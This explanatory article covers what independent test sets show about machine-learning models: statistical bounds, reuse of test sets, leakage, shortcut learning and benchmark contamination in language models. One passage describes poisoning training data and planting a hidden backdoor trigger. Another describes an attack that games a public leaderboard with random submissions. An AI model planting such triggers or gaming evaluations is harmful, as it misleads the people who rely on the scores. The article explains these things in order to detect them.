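# Independent test datasets: what they establish about data and models, and why they can miss decisions made for the wrong reasons

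## What is an independent test set, and what is it used to check?

An independent test set is a collection of cases with known answers that developers set aside while building a machine-learning model and then use to measure how often the finished model is right. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), defines a model as a "mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction based on new input data", produced when a training algorithm learns from data. The IMDRF works towards a common approach among regulators. Developers test a model on cases that were not used to build it because it will be used on new cases, whose answers are not yet known.

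Suppose a hospital wants a program that takes a chest X-ray and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. It has 10,000 old X-rays, and a radiologist has labeled each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The developers split the X-rays into three parts. An algorithm uses the first 7,000, the training data, to adjust the model's parameters (internal numbers, of which there may be millions) until the outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers use the next 1,000, the validation data, to compare versions of the model and choose settings that the algorithm does not adjust, such as how long to train. They run the model on the last 2,000, the test data, only after they have settled on one version.

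The training films cannot show whether a model will work on new patients, because a model with millions of parameters can reproduce their labels without learning anything that applies to those patients. This failure is called overfitting, and researchers usually catch it by testing the model on films that were not used in training.

The result of the test is usually a single number. Accuracy is the share of cases that the model gets right. It is easy to understand and easy to misread: if one test film in ten shows pneumonia, a program that outputs "no pneumonia" for every film has an accuracy of 90% and no medical use. For this reason medical papers often give the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as well. Most models produce a score for each case, and somebody has to pick a threshold above which the score counts as a "yes". The AUROC does without the threshold.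 It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With *m* positive and *n* negative cases,

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / (*m* × *n*).

If three pneumonia films score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four healthy films score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs of one pneumonia film and one healthy film. Only one pair (0.4 against 0.6) is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The accuracy is 5/7 with a threshold of 0.5 and 6/7 with a threshold of 0.35. The program that gives the same output for every film ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

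Both measures compare outputs with labels and ignore how the model got from the film to the output. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to reach its output. On a chest X-ray, features include a cloudy patch in the lung, the overall contrast and any lettering in the corner. The intended features are those that the people setting the task want the model to use, here the signs of disease in the lung. A shortcut is an unintended feature that predicts the label in the available data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, if our hospital X-rayed its sickest patients in bed, with a portable machine that printed a small mark on each film, the mark would predict pneumonia there but not at a hospital that used the portable machine for everybody.

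### Three senses of "independent"

Writers on the subject use "independent" in at least three senses, often without saying which.

In the narrowest sense, an independent test set shares no cases with the training data. Keeping the files separate does not guarantee this, because one patient may have had five X-rays. If three are in the training data and two are in the test data, the model is tested partly on a patient whose other X-rays were used to train it. The fourth of the ten guiding principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is that developers consider and address every source of dependence between the two sets, including factors related to patients, sites and how the data were acquired.

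In a second sense, test films are independent if they have not influenced the model. Films the training algorithm has never seen can still do so. If the developers try forty versions and keep the one with the best result on the test films, those films have helped to choose the model and have in effect become validation data. The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, also separates these roles. In *Article 3*, the page of the European Commission's guide that sets out the Act's definitions, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters, validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune its other settings, and testing data to provide "an independent evaluation" before the system goes on the market. The article's 68 definitions do not include one for "independent".

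Finally, "independent" can mean that somebody collected the test data separately, for example at another hospital or in a later year.

From here on, a test set is called independent if it meets the first two conditions, meaning that it shares no cases with the training data and did not influence any choice made in building the model. A test set that meets the third condition, because it comes from a separate collection, is called external. One that comes from the same collection as the training data, like the 2,000 films above, is called internal. Either kind may or may not be independent. The 2,000 films are internal and independent because they were locked away during development. Films from a hospital in another city would be external but not independent if the developers consulted them every week while adjusting the model.

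An external set normally comes from a different distribution (the population of cases, with their frequencies, from which a dataset is drawn). Another hospital has different machines, older or younger patients, and more or less pneumonia. A random split of one collection keeps all of this the same on both sides, apart from sampling luck. Medical writers tend to call a test on outside data "external validation", which is unrelated to validation data in the sense above. IMDRF uses the phrase this way in its fourth principle, where it calls for external validation in proportion to risk. It does not tie the independence of the test set to risk, although the word "appropriately" before "independent" leaves some room.

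*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025), which proposes a discipline for studying trained models, ranks evaluations by how the test data relate to the training data. Level 0 is no evaluation, which includes using a model for a task it was never designed for. At level 1, developers evaluate the model on its own training data. This is common in classical statistics, where strong assumptions about how the data arose make it defensible. Level 2 uses a random split or a related method such as cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. Biecek and Samek call such test data "optimistic" because using them assumes that the model will work under the same conditions as those in its training data, and they cite the Covid pandemic as a reminder that this assumption may not hold. At level 3, the test data differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as coming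 from a later period, another region or a different device. Audit teams in financial institutions test large credit-scoring models this way.

At the two remaining levels, an opponent searches for inputs on which the model fails. The opponent at level 4 has no access to the model's inner workings and has to try different inputs, as a driver might try different mileages on an insurer's form to see which one lowers the premium. At level 5 the opponent has the whole model and can compute from its parameters which changes to an input will do the most damage. Biecek and Samek add that developers rarely examine models at the higher levels.

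On this scale, an internal test set is at level 2 and an external one is at level 3. The scale is useful for showing how far usual practice is from the top level, but it leaves out the second sense of independence. A level 3 test stays at level 3 even if the developers have rerun it thirty times and changed the model after each run.

### A check on the data as well as on the model

People also use the test set, often tacitly, to check the training data as well as the model. A model learns from its data, so faults in the data should lead to mistakes on a good test set. The risks IMDRF lists in this area include too little training data for some demographic groups, missing data, labelling errors, and drift, meaning that conditions change after the data were collected. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel, 2020), a review of the security of neural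 networks and similar systems from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, treats correct labels and the absence of bias as central to data quality, and cites work in which as many as 30% of the labels in a dataset may be wrong. If our hospital had trained only on films of adults, and the test set contained children in the proportion in which they arrive at the hospital, errors on the children would lower the score. By this reasoning, a good result on good test data is evidence that the training data were at least good enough.

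An independent test set is attractive partly because it saves work. Instead of rechecking 7,000 training labels, researchers can carefully check 2,000 test labels and use the model's test score to judge the training data.

However, this inference holds only if the test data are good and the fault in the training data makes the model get cases in the test set wrong. IMDRF also has principles for test data: the datasets should represent the intended patients in sufficient numbers, and the reference standard, which developers use to judge whether an output is right, should be fit for its purpose. Not every fault produces errors on the test set, as Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel illustrate with examples of sabotage. If an attacker corrupts training data to make the model worse in general, testing will reveal the problem because accuracy drops. If the attack affects only stop signs in a system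 that reads traffic signs, it changes the results for a small fraction of the test set and is harder to notice. An attacker can also plant a hidden trigger, so that a face-recognition system identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as a certain person. Overall accuracy then stays the same, because practically no ordinary photograph contains those sunglasses.

Something similar can happen without an attacker. In the example of the mark from the portable X-ray machine, each film is genuine and each label may be correct, so checking the records one by one would reveal no errors. The problem is that the mark and the disease tend to appear together across the whole collection. An internal test set has the same pattern, so a model that has learned to look for the mark will do well on it.

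### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Hans, a horse that the German schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in the early 1900s. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar, and he answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for tricks and found none. People could ask Hans new questions, so he was not reciting a fixed list. He also answered some questioners other than his owner, which made these sessions a fairly convincing test on new cases.

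Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst then tested the horse under controlled conditions. His report on the case, *Clever Hans* (published in German in 1907 and in English in 1911), describes how he alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. When Hans had to tap out numerals shown on cards, he was right in 98% of 42 trials of the first kind and in 8% of 49 trials of the second. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst another, so that only Hans could have known the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, and 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each sum knowing the answer. Without the alternation, a run of failures on one afternoon might have meant only that the horse was tired.

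To find out what Hans was using, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when the questioner was in view and 6% when the questioner was certainly out of view. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he was right in 72% of those. Von Osten had counted such doubtful trials as trials without sight, and several observers concluded that the horse did not need to see anybody. When a test removes a cue only partly, the cue can therefore appear to play no role.

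The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, the questioner would bend forward very slightly, and Hans would begin to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head would jerk slightly upward, and Hans would stop. Von Osten had no idea that he was doing this. Pfungst also reports that questioners could make the horse fail by suppressing the movements, and make him respond at will by producing them deliberately. Likewise, we say here that a model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change the output.

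The phrase "right for the wrong reason" comes from this story. A correct output is right for the wrong reason when it depends on a shortcut rather than the intended features. Hans got 29 sums right by relying on the questioner's head instead of the numbers. He also got three right when nobody knew the answer, which Pfungst put down to accident. Lucky guesses are unlikely to continue over many trials, but a shortcut keeps producing right answers as long as the cue is present. More questions from people who knew the answers would therefore not have revealed that Hans was using one.

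Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, apply the story of Hans to machine learning. Their examples include a prize-winning image classifier that recognised boats by the water around them, trains by the rails, and horses by a copyright mark on the photographs. They write that such models perform well on their test sets but "will certainly fail" in the real world, where a boat may be sitting on a trailer. "Certainly" is too strong, because how often such a model fails, if at all, depends on how many boats on trailers it is shown. Hans, likewise, would have kept succeeding with any visible questioner who knew the answer and moved his head. But Samek and Müller are still right that the test set does not reveal the problem.

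Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel write that a test set gives only "heuristic guarantees" of how a model will perform on new data, and no formal statement that the model is correct or robust. If the model's structure is too complex for people to interpret, testing doesn't let them understand its decisions either. A model may do well on the test set "by having learnt only spurious correlations in the training data" (shortcuts). They conclude that developers must construct the test set carefully, and they recommend adding methods intended to explain a model's decisions, which have often exposed problems that extensive testing had missed.

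This is a judgement in a review article, not an experimental result, and "heuristic" may understate the test's value, since under the right conditions statistics can put limits on the error in a score. The remark about understanding is harder to dispute. If a model is simple enough to read, like a short list of rules, we learn how it decides by reading it, not from the test set. The sentence about spurious correlations is more troubling for anyone who uses the test to check data, because a model can score well even when the data contain such a correlation.

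## What does a score on an independent test set establish?

A score on an independent test set estimates how often the model will be wrong on new cases from the same distribution, and statistical methods can provide a margin of error for that estimate. Suppose the hospital's developers settle on one version of their pneumonia program before anybody draws the test films. Each film the program gets wrong counts as a loss of 1, and each film it gets right as a loss of 0. The expected loss, *R*, is the probability that the program is wrong on a random film from the distribution. Nobody can observe *R* directly, but the developers can compute the test loss, *r*, the average loss on the *n* test films.

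Each test film is a random draw from the distribution, so its loss is 1 with probability *R* and 0 otherwise. The mean of this loss is *R*, and so is the mean of *r*, the average of *n* such losses. Statisticians therefore call *r* an unbiased estimate of *R*. One test set may contain easy films and another hard ones, but the differences between *r* and *R* average to zero over all the test sets that the developers might have drawn.

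This reasoning does not work for the training films, because the algorithm has fitted the program to them. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test on held-out data gives a valid estimate because the model is independent of that data.

### How far off can the score be?

An unbiased estimate can still be a long way off in a single test. Hoeffding's inequality, which Blum and Hardt (2015) use in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, limits the chance of a large error. For any margin *e*,

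probability that *r* and *R* differ by more than *e* ≤ 2 exp(−2*e*²*n*).

To keep this probability down to *d*, it is enough to have

*n* ≥ ln(2/*d*) / (2*e*²).

For a margin of 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, *e* is 0.01 and *d* is 0.05. Dividing ln 40 (about 3.69) by 0.0002 gives about 18,400 cases. With the hospital's 2,000 films, the margin is about 3 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many films.

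Neither formula includes the number of parameters or the size of the training set. A model with a billion parameters therefore needs no larger test set than a list of four rules, which is much of the reason people test models whose workings nobody can follow. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) makes the related point that if we had a usable theoretical guarantee for the model, we would hardly need to hold data out.

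Hoeffding's inequality holds for every possible error rate, so it is cautious. In practice researchers usually report a narrower interval based on the normal distribution. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* cases right, the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For an accuracy of 90% on 1,000 cases, the 95% interval extends about 1.9 points either side, compared with 4.3 points under Hoeffding's inequality. The 95% describes the procedure, which will produce an interval that misses the true value for about one test set in twenty. Nobody can tell from a given interval whether it is one of those that miss. The AUROC needs a different formula because it compares pairs of cases instead of averaging a separate loss for each case.

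The interval is much wider for small parts of a test set. If 50 of the 1,000 films show children and the program gets 90% of those right, the margin for children is about 8.3 points, so its true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Likewise, if one in ten films in a test set of 2,000 shows pneumonia, the share of pneumonia cases that the program catches is measured on only 200 films. If that share is 90%, its margin is about 4.2 points.

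### No failures so far

When a test turns up no failures, the usual interval is useless because *p* = 1 makes its width zero. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. This probability is about e⁻³, or 5%, when *q* is 3/*n*, and lower when *q* is higher. So at 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

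For 2,000 clean films, the rule gives a failure rate of at most 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. For 50 clean films of children, it gives at most 6%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 cases requires about 300,000 cases without a failure. If one failure occurs, the same kind of calculation gives a requirement of about 474,000 cases in all. Developers who find a failure will normally want to repair the model instead, but the repaired model is a new model, so the count starts again with fresh cases.

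### The assumptions

All these formulas treat the *n* cases as separate random draws. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) mentions a competition with a test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. If the recordings were 4,000 separate draws, the margin would be at most about 1.5 points. But as evidence of how well a model would do on an eighth person, they are closer to seven cases than to 4,000.

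The labels also have to be right, because the loss compares the program's output with the recorded label. Strictly, *r* estimates how often the program disagrees with whoever labelled the films.

*R* is also specific to one distribution. Suppose the program classifies 95% of adults and 70% of children correctly. Its accuracy is 92.5% in a hospital where one patient in ten is a child, and 70% in a children's hospital. Testing on ten times as many films from the first hospital would narrow the interval around 92.5% without moving the estimate closer to 70%.

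The argument doesn't depend on which features a program uses. The interval would be just as valid for a program that based its output only on the mark left by the portable X-ray machine, as long as the hospital kept using the machine in the same way.

### Testing on the same films again

The remaining assumption is that the developers fixed the model before the test. In ordinary work, this is the assumption they break most often. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes choosing a model's settings by their test scores as common practice. How much harm this does depends on how the developers do it.

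In the mildest case, the developers fix *k* versions in advance and test them all on the same films. The chance that at least one score is off by more than *e* is no greater than the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), which gives 2*k* exp(−2*e*²*n*). With 40 versions, a margin of 1 point for every score takes about 36,900 cases, instead of the 18,400 needed for one version. With 1,000 versions, it takes about 53,000. Developers can therefore test many fixed models with a fairly small loss of precision, if they report the wider margin.

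Reporting the winner's score as if it had been the only one tends to overstate the winner's accuracy. Suppose all 40 versions have a true accuracy of 90% and make their mistakes on unrelated films. On a test set of 2,000, the best version will score nearly 91.5% on average, and the extra 1.5 points are luck. In practice, versions of one program tend to fail on the same films, which makes the bias smaller.

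But developers rarely fix their versions in advance. They see how version 1 scores and design version 2 in response. Version 2 then depends on the test films through version 1's score, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that keeping the test set secret does not prevent this, since the scores alone create the dependence.

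Blum and Hardt give an extreme example, an attack on a competition's public ranking that doesn't use the data at all. The attacker submits *k* lists of random yes-or-no answers and keeps those that score at least 50%, which by luck tend to match slightly more than half of the hidden labels. He then combines them by majority vote on each case, and their small advantages add up. The final list beats 50% on the *n* test cases by an amount that grows with √(*k*/*n*), although it does no better than chance on new cases. For models fixed in advance, the error grows only with √(log *k*/*n*).

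Reusing a test set can inflate a model's score even when nobody cheats. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst following a common routine. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 test cases, each with 10,000 attributes of random noise, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, chose the 500 with the strongest correlation in the training data, and built a model that classified cases by a vote of these attributes. It scored over 63% on the test set. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The analyst's mistake was to use the same test set both to select the attributes and to score the model built from them.

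### Limiting what the developers learn

A test set can stay reliable through a good deal of reuse if each use reveals little about it. Dwork and colleagues explain this by counting bits. If a developer can write down everything she has learned from the test set in *b* bits, that information can lead her to at most 2ᵇ different models, and a union bound covers them all. By the formula for *k* models, each bit adds about 3,500 to the number of cases needed for a margin of 1 point. A "yes" or "no" takes one bit to write down, while an exact score on 2,000 films has 2,001 possible values and takes about 11 bits.

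Blum and Hardt's answer to the attack, the Ladder mechanism, uses this idea. When somebody submits a model, the organiser publishes its rounded score only if it beats the best so far by more than a set step. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old best score. With a step of 1 point, the published figure can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit, so the whole history of answers has a short description. Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the published best score is then at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduces the rate to about 1/*n*^0.4 with a randomised version. The drawback is that a competitor whose model does not improve on the best score learns nothing else about it.

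The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues can answer more kinds of question. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares an average on the training data with the same average on the test data. If the two agree to within a threshold, the developer gets the training figure, and so learns only that they agree. If they differ by more, she gets the test figure with random noise added. After a fixed number of these noisy answers, the algorithm stops answering. Random noise in both the comparison and the test figure ensures that no single test case has much effect on what she sees, a property known as differential privacy. When Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with Thresholdout and a threshold of 4 points, the analyst no longer overfitted to the test set, although the accuracy she saw could be wrong by up to 4 points.

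### What years of reuse did in practice

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that the test set would ideally stay in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. Machine-learning researchers have mostly published test sets as benchmarks instead, and thousands of teams compare their models on them for years. By the reasoning above, the scores should have become badly inflated, and two studies in 2019 checked whether they had.

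Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, but the models' ranking hardly changed.

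The drop could come from sampling error, overfitting to the old test set, or a difference between the two test sets' distributions. Sampling error is too small to explain it, since the 95% margin for 10,000 new images is at most 1 point. Overfitting should have made the newest models lose the most, because their developers had the most earlier scores to learn from. Those models tended to lose slightly less: each point of progress on the old ImageNet test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 with about 1.7. That leaves a difference between the distributions. Recht and colleagues recovered the old ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

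The trend across models does not rule out that all their original scores were inflated. But Recht and colleagues programmed one of the models themselves, reconstructing a method that predates the neural networks, and it lost 11.0 points, about as much as the best network. Tuning by other people is unlikely to explain that drop. The best network's original score had a margin of error of less than half a point, so a slight change in how people chose the photographs mattered far more than sampling error, even though everyone involved was trying to keep the distribution the same.

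Roelofs and colleagues avoided this difficulty by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model. Kaggle splits each test set in two, usually at random. Teams see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner at the end. If teams overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. Mostly, the public scores were not higher, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. In two of the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores of the top tenth of submissions differed by up to about 1 point, with the public scores higher in one competition and the private scores higher in the other.

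Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. One of the five used a non-random split. The other four had small test sets; one consisted of recordings from seven people, and another had a public part with 90 cases. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 cases to protect against overfitting through reuse. They do not claim that no overfitting occurred. Closer analysis revealed more small irregularities, and the best submissions had the most.

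The damage may have been so slight because, as Blum and Hardt had already suggested, people who use the test set only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder mechanism by hand. It also helps if the task has many classes, according to research reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026). That paper, which is about AI agents that do machine-learning research, also describes Arora and Zhang's proposal to measure overfitting by counting the bits needed to describe a model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set.

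The reassuring results come from ordinary use of large test sets and do not extend to every kind of tuning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines automatic searches for a model's settings, which can overfit to the validation data used to compare those settings. About 40% of the searches showed some overfitting. Repeated cross-validation reduced it considerably compared with a single held-out set.

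Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Ladder, the reusable holdout and the Kaggle study, published the book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* in 2025. In an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that benchmarks reliably produce rankings. If one model beats another on ImageNet, it usually does so on other image collections too, although the accuracies themselves change from one collection to the next. A ranking helps researchers choose which method to develop further, but it is less useful to our hospital, which has to know how many cases of pneumonia the program will miss, because even the best of ten programs may miss too many.

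An accuracy figure with its interval estimates a model's accuracy on the distribution that the test cases came from. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls specific accuracy figures "essentially meaningless" because small random fluctuations easily sway them. This misreads the ImageNet result, since random fluctuation is the one cause that Recht and colleagues could exclude by calculation. The paper's other reservation, that rankings are stable only if the models have trained on the same data, is sounder.

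Large language models do not meet that condition. They learn from huge amounts of internet text, and the people who test them often cannot find out what that text included. Hardt writes that a weaker model may score higher than a stronger one because it has seen more material that resembles the test. He proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them. He adds that many current benchmarks combine dozens of tasks into one ranking, and that adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

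## When is a test set not independent, or wrong in itself?

Developers can keep the test cases in a separate file, run the model on them once, and still get a misleading score. Information about those cases may have reached the model by another route, or the recorded answers may be wrong. The margin of error doesn't reflect either problem, because it depends only on the score and the number of cases.

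### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage is information that the model gets in training or testing but would not have in real use. The simplest form is a duplicate, a test case that also occurs in the training data. Suppose 200 of our hospital's 2,000 test films are copies of training films, because the archive stored some records twice. A program that is right on 85% of new films and has memorised the training films will score 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 100% = 86.5%. In general, if a share *s* of the test cases are duplicates and the model gets all of them right, its score exceeds its true accuracy *a* by *s*(1 − *a*). The same copies would add 4 points to the score of a program with a true accuracy of 60%, so duplicates make weak models look closer to strong ones.

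Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews of research that uses machine learning, covering 17 fields. The reviews reported errors in 329 papers and found leakage in every field. One review found errors in all 62 radiology papers it examined, and another found them in 11 of 58 software engineering papers. Kapoor and Narayanan treat 329 as a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

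Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types, from having no test set at all to testing on cases that differ from those the claim is about. Several types arise after the data have been collected correctly. For example, researchers may balance a dataset with few sick patients by copying the sick patients' records several times. If they do this before splitting the data, copies of the same record can end up in both the training and test sets. Comparing the two sets will reveal exact copies, but not different X-rays of the same patient. If a patient's X-rays are in both sets, the model may learn to associate the shape of the patient's ribs with the patient's label, which doesn't help with other patients. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested the model on other images of patients in the training data. Putting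 all of a patient's records in the same set prevents this.

Preprocessing is harder to check. Suppose the developers estimate missing blood counts using all 10,000 records, including the test data. If each estimate is a plain average, the test data have hardly any influence on training. But some procedures estimate a missing value from everything else in the record, including the diagnosis. The estimated blood count then contains information about the diagnosis the model is meant to predict, in both the test and training data.

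Kapoor and Narayanan looked for political science papers claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. They found four, all in leading journals, and all four had mistakes of this sort. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values in the training and test data together. Two others had wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth had used variables that stood in for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better than logistic regression.

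Choosing features by looking at both sets, as the simulated analyst did with the coin-toss labels, is another of the eight types.

Leakage usually inflates the score. The surest way to detect it is to repeat the analysis with every step fitted on the training data alone and see whether the score falls. This requires the code and the data. Kapoor and Narayanan write that nobody could have found the errors in the civil-war papers by reading them. They propose that researchers fill in an information sheet arguing, step by step, why their model is free of leakage.

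### Inputs that contain the outcome

A perfect split doesn't help if the inputs reveal the answer. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Whether such a feature is legitimate depends on what will be known when somebody uses the model, so deciding takes knowledge of the subject.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in 33,158 claims before the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. The models read a short description of a claim and a summary of the facts, and predicted whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other result. The summaries came from the tribunal's written decisions, so a judge who already knew the outcome had chosen the facts and the words. *The CLC-UKET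 Dataset* (2024), an earlier collection of these cases, listed this as a limitation. The instructions for the summaries prohibited stating the outcome, but a phrase such as "claimant failed to" can still reveal it.

The split itself was sound, because all claims from one judgment went to the same side. Human experts marked each of 1,128 claims in the test set as "leaky" if the text seemed to reveal the outcome and "clean" if it did not. They marked 289 as leaky. All but one of the standard classifiers did better on the leaky claims than on the clean ones. The exception used only single words, so it could not pick up a phrase like "judgment for claimant".

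The gap does not prove that the models relied on the giveaway phrases, because a hopeless claim may both be easy to predict and draw blunt language from the judge. Watson and colleagues therefore also intervened on the phrases, using a model with a vocabulary of 5,000 three-word sequences. A language model tagged 200 of these sequences as revealing the outcome. The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes and has a maximum of 100. The F1 score for an outcome combines the share of predictions of that outcome that are right with the share of its actual cases that the model finds.

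The full model scored 62.3, but only 60.9 when Watson and colleagues deleted the 200 sequences from the test texts, so it had been using them. A model trained on the 200 sequences alone scored 56.1, while legal experts given the same summaries scored about 51. A model trained and tested without the sequences scored 61.6, and Watson and colleagues conclude that the rest of the text still contains a useful signal.

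This result depends on the list of 200 sequences, which is rough. On a sample of 30, the language model's judgements matched a law professor's only 53% of the time. One influential sequence on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of a type of claim, which any claimant would know before the hearing. The list also surely misses other wordings that give the same hints, and deleting phrases cannot undo the judge's choice of which facts to include. So the drop of 1.4 points shows that the model used some giveaway phrases, but it does not measure the total inflation. Documents written before the decision would be a better source. Watson and colleagues cite work on the European Court of Human Rights in which performance fell when models were given such documents instead. They also note that these documents may lack facts that legitimately mattered.

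### Test questions in the training text

Contamination is the form of leakage that most affects large language models, whose training text may include the test questions and their answers. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out, which inflates its score.

If outsiders cannot search the training text, they can write a new test that resembles the old one and compare the scores. GSM1k, for example, is a set of grade-school arithmetic problems written to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a public set. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. Models more likely to generate the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that contamination was one cause.

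A gap by itself is ambiguous because the new questions may simply be harder. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, write the relation as

gap = effect of exposure + difference in difficulty,

and only the left-hand side is observable. The difference in difficulty can be large. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, report that on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, clean models lost about 21 points when the questions were reworded. The test authors therefore need evidence that the two versions are equally hard. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a new version of part of a public test that passed four checks of whether it was distinguishable from the original. Even then, it can only serve for models whose training data end before 2024. Another solution is to subtract the gap of a model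 known to be clean, as Xiao and Cheng do.

Rewording the old questions takes less work than writing new ones, but it misses much of the effect of leaked questions. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four models on 100 test questions in their public wording. Accuracy on those questions rose by 25 points compared with questions that had not leaked, and by 19 points on rewordings that the models had never seen. An auditor comparing the original questions with the rewordings would have seen a gap of only 6 points and missed about three-quarters of the effect. Opoku and Banahene found no sign of contamination when they audited five public models this way, and they rightly treat that as weak evidence.

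Xiao and Cheng's results also support using new questions. They used 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions. Models trained on the original test questions scored higher on those questions than on rewordings of them, by 18.7 points more than a clean model did. When the training data contained reworded questions, this comparison showed no gap or even a gap in the opposite direction, but comparing the reworded questions with newly generated ones showed a gap of 33.4 points.

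Some models' output now shows contamination without any comparison. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a preprint from November, tested four base models, which are language models trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced several programming problems in their original order, including a comment with "example" misspelled as "examble". The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options, and the answer. By that standard, the Baidu model leaked 96% of HumanEval (programming problems), 85% of OpenBookQA (elementary science) and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of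 HumanEval, no OpenBookQA questions and under 1% of GSM8K.

A match of this kind is strong evidence of exposure unless the model could have worked out the question without having seen it. Models can do this on WinoGrande, where questions come in pairs that differ by one word, and all four models "leaked" 13 to 14% of the questions. The lack of a match proves little, because a model may have learned a question without writing it out when tested.

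To see how much the scores depended on leaked questions, the researchers counted every leaked question as answered wrong. The Baidu model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four models to last. DeepSeek's fell from 78.0 to 76.5. These adjusted scores are lower limits, not estimates of ability, because a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them. The Baidu model's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7 because only 3.7% of the problems had not leaked, and it solved all of those. On OpenBookQA it answered about 97% of the remaining questions correctly. It may be good at these tasks, or it may have seen those questions too, and we can't tell which from these data.

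For the same reason, the change in ranking does not prove that the Baidu model is the worst of the four. Xiao and Cheng found that rankings barely changed among 47 public models when they switched to reworded questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. They attribute this to contamination having raised all the scores by similar amounts. But these were older models, from the generation of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the rewordings would have hidden part of any effect. The four base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* differ far more in how much they leak, and Xiao and Cheng say that uneven contamination is needed to disturb a ranking.

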